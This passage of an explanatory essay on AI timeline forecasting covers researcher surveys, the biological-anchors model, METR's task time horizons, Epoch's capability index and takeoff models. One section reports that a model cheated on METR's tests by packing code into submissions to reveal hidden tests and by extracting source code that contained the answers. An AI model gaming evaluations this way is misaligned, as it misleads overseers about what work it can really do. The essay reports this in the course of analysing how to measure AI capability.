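| Ben | 6 | 40 | 133 | 37% |
| Chloe | 9 | 60 | 199 | 27% |

The median of the three medians is Ben's 40 years. But the chances in the last column average about 50%, so AI Impacts' method gives a combined forecast of 27 years. For a survey held in 2023, the headline year would be 2050 instead of 2063. Ana is nearly certain by 2050, so the other two need to be only about one-third confident for the average to reach 50%.

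The averaged curve can also give a later date than the median of medians. If the three medians were 10, 15 and 100 years, the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 20 years rather than 15. Both methods are valid. The average treats the panel as a single forecaster who gives equal weight to each member's view, while the median of medians takes the middle member's median.

Early dates are especially easy to misread because a few high estimates can raise the average. In the example, the averaged curve reaches 10% after a little over three years, when Ana gives a 20% chance, Ben 6% and Chloe 4%. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could similarly come from a minority who expected it very soon, so it does not mean that a typical researcher gave a 10% chance.

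Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pointed out that both fitting and averaging require judgement. He preferred to plot the median expert's answer along with the middle half of the answers, which shows how much researchers disagree. The choice of a gamma distribution also matters because its curve eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist.

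### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it happens by a given year. A person with settled beliefs should produce the same curve of probability over time in either format.

The answers differ greatly depending on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, those asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers to get 24 years, or 2047. Each group had roughly 850 people, assigned at random, so the two are unlikely to have held very different beliefs. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same pattern.

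Part of the explanation may be that people hesitate to give large numbers. They often choose a year within a working lifetime when they have to name one, and may choose a small percentage when they have to estimate the probability of an extraordinary event within ten years.

Fitting a curve to the answers can add to the problem. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 9% chance within 10 years, 16% within 20 and 30% within 40. She hasn't said when HLMI becomes more likely than not. But the formula above fits her answers well if *m* is about 78, so the program records a median wait of 78 years, almost twice the longest period she was asked about.

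The 2047 date therefore combines two answers 17 years apart. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-probability question, as Müller and Bostrom did, the headline date would have been about 2040.

### Every task and every occupation

The HLMI and FAOL dates are even further apart. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

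Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. The questions differ in two ways besides the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before dating FAOL, respondents also have to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers will be automated, then name a job likely to be among the last automated and estimate a date for that too.

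The second difference seems more important. Respondents who have just imagined replacing a surgeon, and then a still harder case, have specific obstacles in mind when they reach the general question. The HLMI question covers the same obstacles, because surgery consists of tasks, but it doesn't prompt respondents to think of them. The instruction about disruption probably explains less, because disruption would have to be very likely and last very long to delay a median by seven decades.

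The later date is not necessarily the better one. Thinking through details can correct an overconfident guess, but focusing on the hardest job to automate may make people forget that a machine able to do every other job would help automate it. Respondents to the same survey also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at those rates without accelerating, the median time remaining would be 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this projection was for individual areas of AI, and reaching human-level performance in all of them would take as long as the slowest.

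Nobody has shown which question's answers reflect researchers' considered opinion, so a planner who quotes the December 2024 survey should give both 2042 and 2098.

### Beyond human level

Both sets of surveys asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and 75% within thirty. The mean for thirty years was lower, at 62%, and the most cited researchers gave a median of 50%. The claim that experts expect superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI therefore fits the respondents as a whole much better than it fits the most cited researchers.

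When asked about machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions, AI Impacts' respondents also gave a 10% chance for two years. Their median for thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023. Far fewer people answered this question than took the survey. In 2023 there were 282, according to AI Impacts, because the organisers gave each respondent only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

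Another of the three questions was whether technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, after HLMI. The median probabilities were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The remaining question was whether a modern version of I. J. Good's 1965 argument is broadly correct. In this version, AI that does nearly all research and development makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely.

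The median researcher therefore doubts that superhuman machines would follow within two years of HLMI but considers them more likely than not within thirty. These answers give only rough calendar dates. In the 2023 figures, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years after that imply at least a 30% chance of such machines by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Similarly, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years after that imply at least a 1% chance by 2029. Both calculations assume that an early HLMI would lead to superhuman machines as readily as a late one. Someone who expects HLMI soon because AI is already speeding up its own development would reject that assumption and give higher numbers.

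Many respondents also consider this step dangerous. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio reported that the median was 10% by December 2024. The question has no deadline and doesn't mention HLMI, so the answers don't show when respondents expect HLMI or such a catastrophe.

### Who answers

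Most researchers invited to take part in these surveys do not respond. Those who find advanced AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to reply, which would skew the results toward their views.

Grace answers questions about the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to each researcher individually and describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, after a pilot study tested whether payment increased the response rate, the team offered everyone $50. A response rate of 15% is normal for such a long mailing list, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans.

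This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, though milder bias could remain. The high completion rate covers only people who started the survey, so it isn't evidence about those who never opened it. Grace's strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. That result concerns risk and doesn't establish that the two groups would give the same date for HLMI.

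Some known biases would make the survey's date too late. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than those who did so in North America (in 30 years against 74 in the 2016 survey). People educated in Asia were also less likely to reply in 2023, at 84% of the average rate, so a fuller response would probably have made the date slightly earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents. They see new systems first, and their executives tend to expect faster progress than other experts do. They also have a financial interest in believing that the systems will succeed.

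Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). In total, about two-thirds thought that AGI already exists or will within five years, while AI Impacts' respondents, a very different sample, had seemed to place it decades away.

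The two results are less contradictory than they look. The poll asked about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much less than the AI Impacts standard of doing every task, including physical ones. The poll also took place nearly two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, and AI improved quickly in between. A self-selected group of 103 is also a weak basis for any conclusion about the field. More than half of the respondents (52%) said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI would exist within five years, views that are hard to reconcile. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for artificial superintelligence, defined as AI well above the best human experts in a wide range of fields.

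### Whether researchers can forecast

Grace and colleagues concede that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting them. They note that experts in other fields have often forecast badly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already acting on some view of how fast AI will develop, and she considers the guesses of thousands of informed people better than one official's unstated guess.

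Grace and colleagues also say that the average of many inaccurate guesses can be quite accurate. That is true when the errors are independent, because early guesses cancel late ones, but averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If asking for a probability instead of a year doubles the typical predicted wait, at least one version of the question biases thousands of answers in the same direction, and adding respondents only makes the biased average more precise. AI Impacts uses both versions, which reveals the bias without removing it.

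The survey also asks about narrower tasks, which respondents expect AI to manage sooner. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. For several, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help, the 50% date was 2028 or earlier.

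The forecasts for individual tasks don't fit well with the forecasts for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys became earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI became earlier by 13. Compared with 2016, researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 original tasks but an earlier date for HLMI. Forecasters who based their HLMI estimate on its component tasks would not normally move HLMI earlier while moving most of the tasks later. The respondents may have expected AI to be able to do the remaining tasks soon after the listed ones, or they may have answered the HLMI question from a general impression of how exciting the year had been.

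Researchers also badly misjudged which abilities would come first. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard a year later. AI-written proofs of some open problems appeared less than three years after the 2023 forecast, and mathematicians have accepted them.

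That mistake doesn't show that 2042 is too late for HLMI, because the date of HLMI depends on the last task to be automated. Even if mathematics turned out to be easier to automate than researchers thought, surgery and house wiring could turn out to be harder.

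## Extrapolating compute and task length, 2020 to 2026

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend, as Moravec did with the price of computing. Since 2020 they have relied mainly on two other trends. One is the computation available for training AI systems, which they compare with the amount a very powerful system might need. The other is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete.

### Biological anchors

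*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) presented a model that Ajeya Cotra had built at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, she asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to *train* such a system. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had needed about 10²³.

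Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so she took several estimates from biology and gave each a weight:

- **Lifetime (5%):** the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴. Cotra raised her central estimate to about 10²⁸ because she expected artificial learning to be less efficient than the brain's.
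- **Brain-sized network (65%):** the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much work per second as a brain. There are three versions, depending on whether the system has to act for seconds, for days or weeks, or for years before it learns how well it did. Longer waits make each training example more expensive.
- **Genome (10%):** the computation needed to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
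- **Evolution (10%):** the computation in all animal nervous systems since they first appeared, most of it in tiny worms. This is more than a trillion times the lifetime figure.

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, according to a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

Each anchor is a spread of values around a central estimate, and the anchors together form one probability distribution over the computation required. Cotra then projected how much computation the largest AI developer could afford each year. This depends on how much it is willing to spend, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount the developer could afford that year.

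*Biological Anchors*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that the model put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are dates by which somebody could afford to train such a system, and building it would take longer.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI twelve years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The first reason changes the event being forecast, so not all of the shift reflects new evidence about the speed of AI progress.

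### One wrong growth rate

It is too early to score the 2052 date, but the model's inputs can be checked. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. She assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of its use, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

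A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a transformative system needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020. At a constant growth factor *g* per year, the wait is

12 / log₁₀(*g*)

With *g* = 3.6 the wait is about 22 years, so the crossing comes in 2042. Cotra's own median was ten years later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy. With *g* = 10.7 the wait is just under 12 years, and the crossing comes in 2032. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises *g* to about 8.3 and moves the crossing to 2033, so this one input accounts for nearly all the difference.

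Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a system that did not exist. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

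The model also treated its growth rates as known. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this made it overconfident. If Cotra had used a range of values for the rate of algorithmic progress, the model would have given early dates a higher probability than the roughly 10% it gave them.

### Whether the anchors carry any information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, called this kind of forecast "the trick that never works". He argued that a brain and an engineered system use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is no evidence of the amount the other needs. Someone in 1900 could not have predicted when the aeroplane would be invented from the energy a bird uses. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant before the forecast date.

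In reply, Astral Codex Ten points out that the date hardly depends on the choice of anchor. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the date. But agreement with the average is not evidence that any of the anchors is right.

A better reply is that the method works without the biological anchors. Suppose a forecaster ignores every anchor and thinks the compute requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between GPT-3's 10²³ and 10⁴³. Her median requirement is 10³³, ten orders of magnitude above GPT-3. She expects compute to reach that level in 2038 at Cotra's growth rate and in 2030 at the measured rate. The date depends mostly on the growth rate, which people can measure. Yudkowsky is therefore right about the anchors but goes too far in rejecting the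 method. The threshold is still a guess, though, and a forecaster who starts with a narrower range can get a very different date.

His prediction about new methods has not come true so far. AI has advanced mainly through larger versions of a known approach, though developers made one important addition in 2024 by training models to reason at length before answering. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained that the elaborate model rested on a few rough numbers, above all the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. That assumption was not the main source of error, but he also briefly cited the algorithmic forecast as another reason for doubt.

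### METR's time horizon

Training computation is an input, and a forecaster would rather extend a measure of what the systems can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, proposed one in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. They measured it in four steps:

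1. Have people with relevant expertise do each task, and average the time of the successful attempts. The original 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranged from a few seconds to many hours.
2. Have the AI system attempt the same tasks, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and read off where it crosses 50%.
4. Plot the horizons of successive leading systems against their release dates, and fit a doubling time.

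The curve in the third step is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon.

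In the same example, the horizon falls much further at 99% reliability, to about ten minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that this happens because a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. Its success rate would then halve with each additional 50% horizon of task length, which gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. An army that needs 99% reliability from planning software would therefore learn little from a 16-hour horizon measured at 50% reliability.

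### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table takes its figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (April 2026), and adds METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
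| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 240-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months.

The published doubling time for task length has varied with the period and the test suite. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with more tasks and new testing software. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days under the old version and 89 days under the new one, while the full series since 2019 gave 196 days. In March METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5's fell from 214 minutes to about three hours.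 Most estimates of the doubling time later in 2026 were about four months.

These differences compound quickly. Doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth in a year, doubling every four months means 8-fold, and doubling every 196 days means less than 4-fold.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best systems. METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it can do, and most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean that the horizon had been doubling every eight months since GPT-5, slower than the old trend, while the high end would mean about every six weeks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons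 of Frontier AI Models* page has no figures for some major releases.

METR's staff found the pace hard to forecast. One wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by then. In an earlier informal poll, about ten METR staff gave an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported such a figure.

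On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader set of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, the models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

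### Ten months, or three and a half years

A full-time employee works about 167 hours in a month. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 22 months if it doubles every 196 days. Counting from March 2026, AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one working month between January 2027 and January 2028.

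Kwa and colleagues had forecast slower progress to a similar threshold. They expected AI systems to automate many month-long software tasks within five years of March 2025, if their results carried over to real work.

The date depends on what "a month-long task" means. At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, so a working month of 167 hours is 5.4 doublings away. METR's testers also knew the field but had never seen the particular project. Someone who already works on it may be up to ten times as fast, so what METR counts as a 167-hour task could take that person 17 hours. A system might therefore need a METR horizon of 1,670 hours to do what takes that person a month.

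| Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days | At four months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| One working month for an insider, 50% success | 6.7 | 20 months | 27 months | 43 months |

All nine dates come from the same test results, and the latest is more than four times as far off as the earliest. In mid-2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put 80% success on month-long tasks about four years away, which meant 2029, using a doubling time of 170 days. The dates in the second row of the table now run from mid-2027 to early 2029.

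None of these dates is a forecast of superhuman machine intelligence. A system with a one-month horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a competent programmer a month. It could work faster than the programmer and run in thousands of copies, but the measure does not require it to be better at anything. The measure also covers only tasks like those in the test, so a system could write software for a month unaided and still be unable to repair a lorry, run a negotiation or choose a good research question. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the original study provides little evidence about artificial general intelligence, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have since grown faster than the original trend, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts but does not affect the broader point about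 general intelligence.

A forecaster who extrapolates from long software tasks to superhuman machines must also claim that AI will speed up its own development. Cotra, who now works at METR, relied on such a feedback loop in November 2026 when she said that some new evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also thought this evidence needed to be much better and more plentiful.

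### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people and sometimes from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

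A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months. An error in the growth rate would matter more, as with Moravec's dates, and one possible source of such an error hasn't been tested. If METR's testers were more skilled on the longer tasks, METR recorded those tasks as shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy tasks, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

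In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more fundamentally that the sample of testers is tiny and drawn largely from METR's own circle. The reanalysis answers part of this objection, because a bias that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the trend. But the reanalysis doesn't make the horizon a good measure of how long an ordinary programmer would take.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for machines, as Marcus argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). AI systems fail some puzzles about space and movement that people solve in seconds, and computers can do in moments calculations that would take a person years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested how human time relates to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly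 any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easier range, which makes it look more impressive than it was. But the growth from 3 hours to 12 between August 2025 and February 2026 was outside that range, so this effect can't explain why progress seemed to accelerate after o1.

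Human completion times will be harder to measure for longer tasks. If ten people each attempt a 167-hour task, METR has to pay for about a year of skilled work to time one task. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human times from the AI systems' own results instead of commissioning a new human study for every benchmark. That would be cheaper, but the human times would be less independent of the AI systems they are used to measure.

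### When the system cheats

METR's tests rely on the assumption that a system that passes a task has done the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested the same way. For example, the model packed code into its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

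How METR scores cheating can greatly change the horizon. Suppose a system passes 70 of 100 tasks of a given length, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 55% if it counts as failure, and 65% if METR drops the 15 tasks. If *k* is 1 and the tasks are eight hours long, the 50% horizons are about 19, 10 and 15 hours. A real system may also cheat mostly on the longest tasks, which most affect a strong model's horizon.

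Counting cheats as failures is the right choice for estimating what work the system will deliver. It probably understates what the system could do if it were prevented from cheating, because the system may have been able to complete some of those tasks legitimately.

### Messy work

METR can check its original tasks automatically because each has a clear goal and a definite answer. Office work is often different. Timothy Lee noted that people's tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that its tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and carry only a small penalty for a single mistake. On a battlefield, there are both allies and enemies, and a single mistake can have severe consequences.

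Training may widen the gap. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones shape its later behaviour. This is easiest in subjects such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check success, and these are also the easiest subjects to benchmark.

In 2026 Google and OpenAI published data on real tasks inside their own research departments. In November Ramez Naam used the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates in METR's terms for comparable models were about six to nine hours, 33 to 41 times as long. An insider's tenfold advantage could explain much of the difference, but the estimates would still differ by a factor of three or four.

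Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than those on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Its figures support his argument at one reliability level but not at another.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
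| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark's four. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only from 13 to 16 minutes, because the agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

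This is a rough calculation from four rounded percentages, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range they cover. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the staff handed over harder tasks, true progress was faster than the table shows. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

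So the benchmark's growth rate may apply to real work where a 50% success rate is useful, such as work a researcher can quickly check and retry. The rate is a poor predictor of when people can leave a system unsupervised.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' scores on many benchmarks and doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values so that the difference between ability and difficulty best predicts the scores. It can add a hard new benchmark and still compare new models with older ones, as long as some models have been scored on both the old and new benchmarks.

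GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

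Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a slope of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. Both are closer to the four-month doubling than to METR's 89 days, and they put the one-month horizon in the spring of 2027 rather than in January.

This confirmation is weaker than it seems. The five-point rule comes from the models METR has tested, so applying it to later ones is another extrapolation. Both measures also depend on benchmarks with clear answers, so neither would reveal a lack of judgement. Differences that matter to the horizon are also lost in a single score. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167, so the model at the top of the index may not be able to do the longest software tasks.

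Anthropic's slope is much steeper. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of the index. At the new rate of about 29 points a year, the five-point rule would give a doubling every two months.

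A forecaster should hesitate to extend that line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a short post with alternative versions of METR's chart, found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. The jump happens only once, so this reading gives later dates than extending the line does. Part of the rise also came from Anthropic catching up with competitors, which can't continue once it leads. Outsiders have little evidence to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

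### Compute and electricity

Both kinds of trend have depended on growing amounts of computation. According to Epoch, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. If that growth continues, chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, and training runs stay the same length, the power they draw will have to grow about 2.6-fold a year, or more than 100-fold in five years. A 100-megawatt site would then need 11 gigawatts, about the output of eleven large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a run over several sites or let it go on for longer, but they also have to pay for the chips. In 2025, Redwood Research forecast that compute growth would start slowing around the end of the decade.

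Some of the faster progress since 2024 may come from a one-time change. Developers used to spend a small part of their computation on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part tenfold or more without making the total much larger. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total, it can at most double by displacing other training. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

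These limits matter little over the ten months from a 16-hour horizon to the earliest date for a 167-hour one, because companies have already ordered the chips and power for 2027. They matter much more for a forecast that extends a four-month doubling time to 2031, which means fifteen more doublings, or a 33,000-fold increase. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months after 2028, a forecaster who kept using the old rate would expect twice as many doublings from then on as would occur.

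## From automated AI research to superhuman intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters use trends in compute and task length to estimate when AI will be able to do long software tasks. To predict when superhuman machine intelligence will arrive, they also need to estimate takeoff, the time between AI that matches humans or automates AI research and AI well above human level. Since 2023, forecasters and economists have tried to estimate how fast I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" would be and whether the gains would shrink with each redesign.

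### Davidson's model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's biological anchors. Cotra had projected the growth of compute and algorithms from outside. Davidson let AI itself speed that growth up. His model has four steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute needed to train AI that could do every human job, and the smaller amount needed for AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.
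2. Project spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress.
3. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, let it do them in AI research, chip design and the wider economy, so that the trends in step 2 speed up.
4. Read off when effective compute passes each of the two levels.

Davidson predicted about three years between the 20% and 100% levels, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Readers can try other assumptions in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

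The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do every job than to do a fifth of them, and on how fast effective compute grows. If AI needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, as it did between 2020 and 2025, the takeoff lasts 3.9 years. A three-year takeoff would require 22-fold growth a year. Nobody has measured the gap, and if it were a factor of 100, the takeoff would take half as long.

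### The returns to research

Later models are mainly about software, because a company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the pace of research.

But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Since the research also goes twice as fast, the time changes by a factor of

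2^(1/*r*) / 2

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 23 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 40 months |
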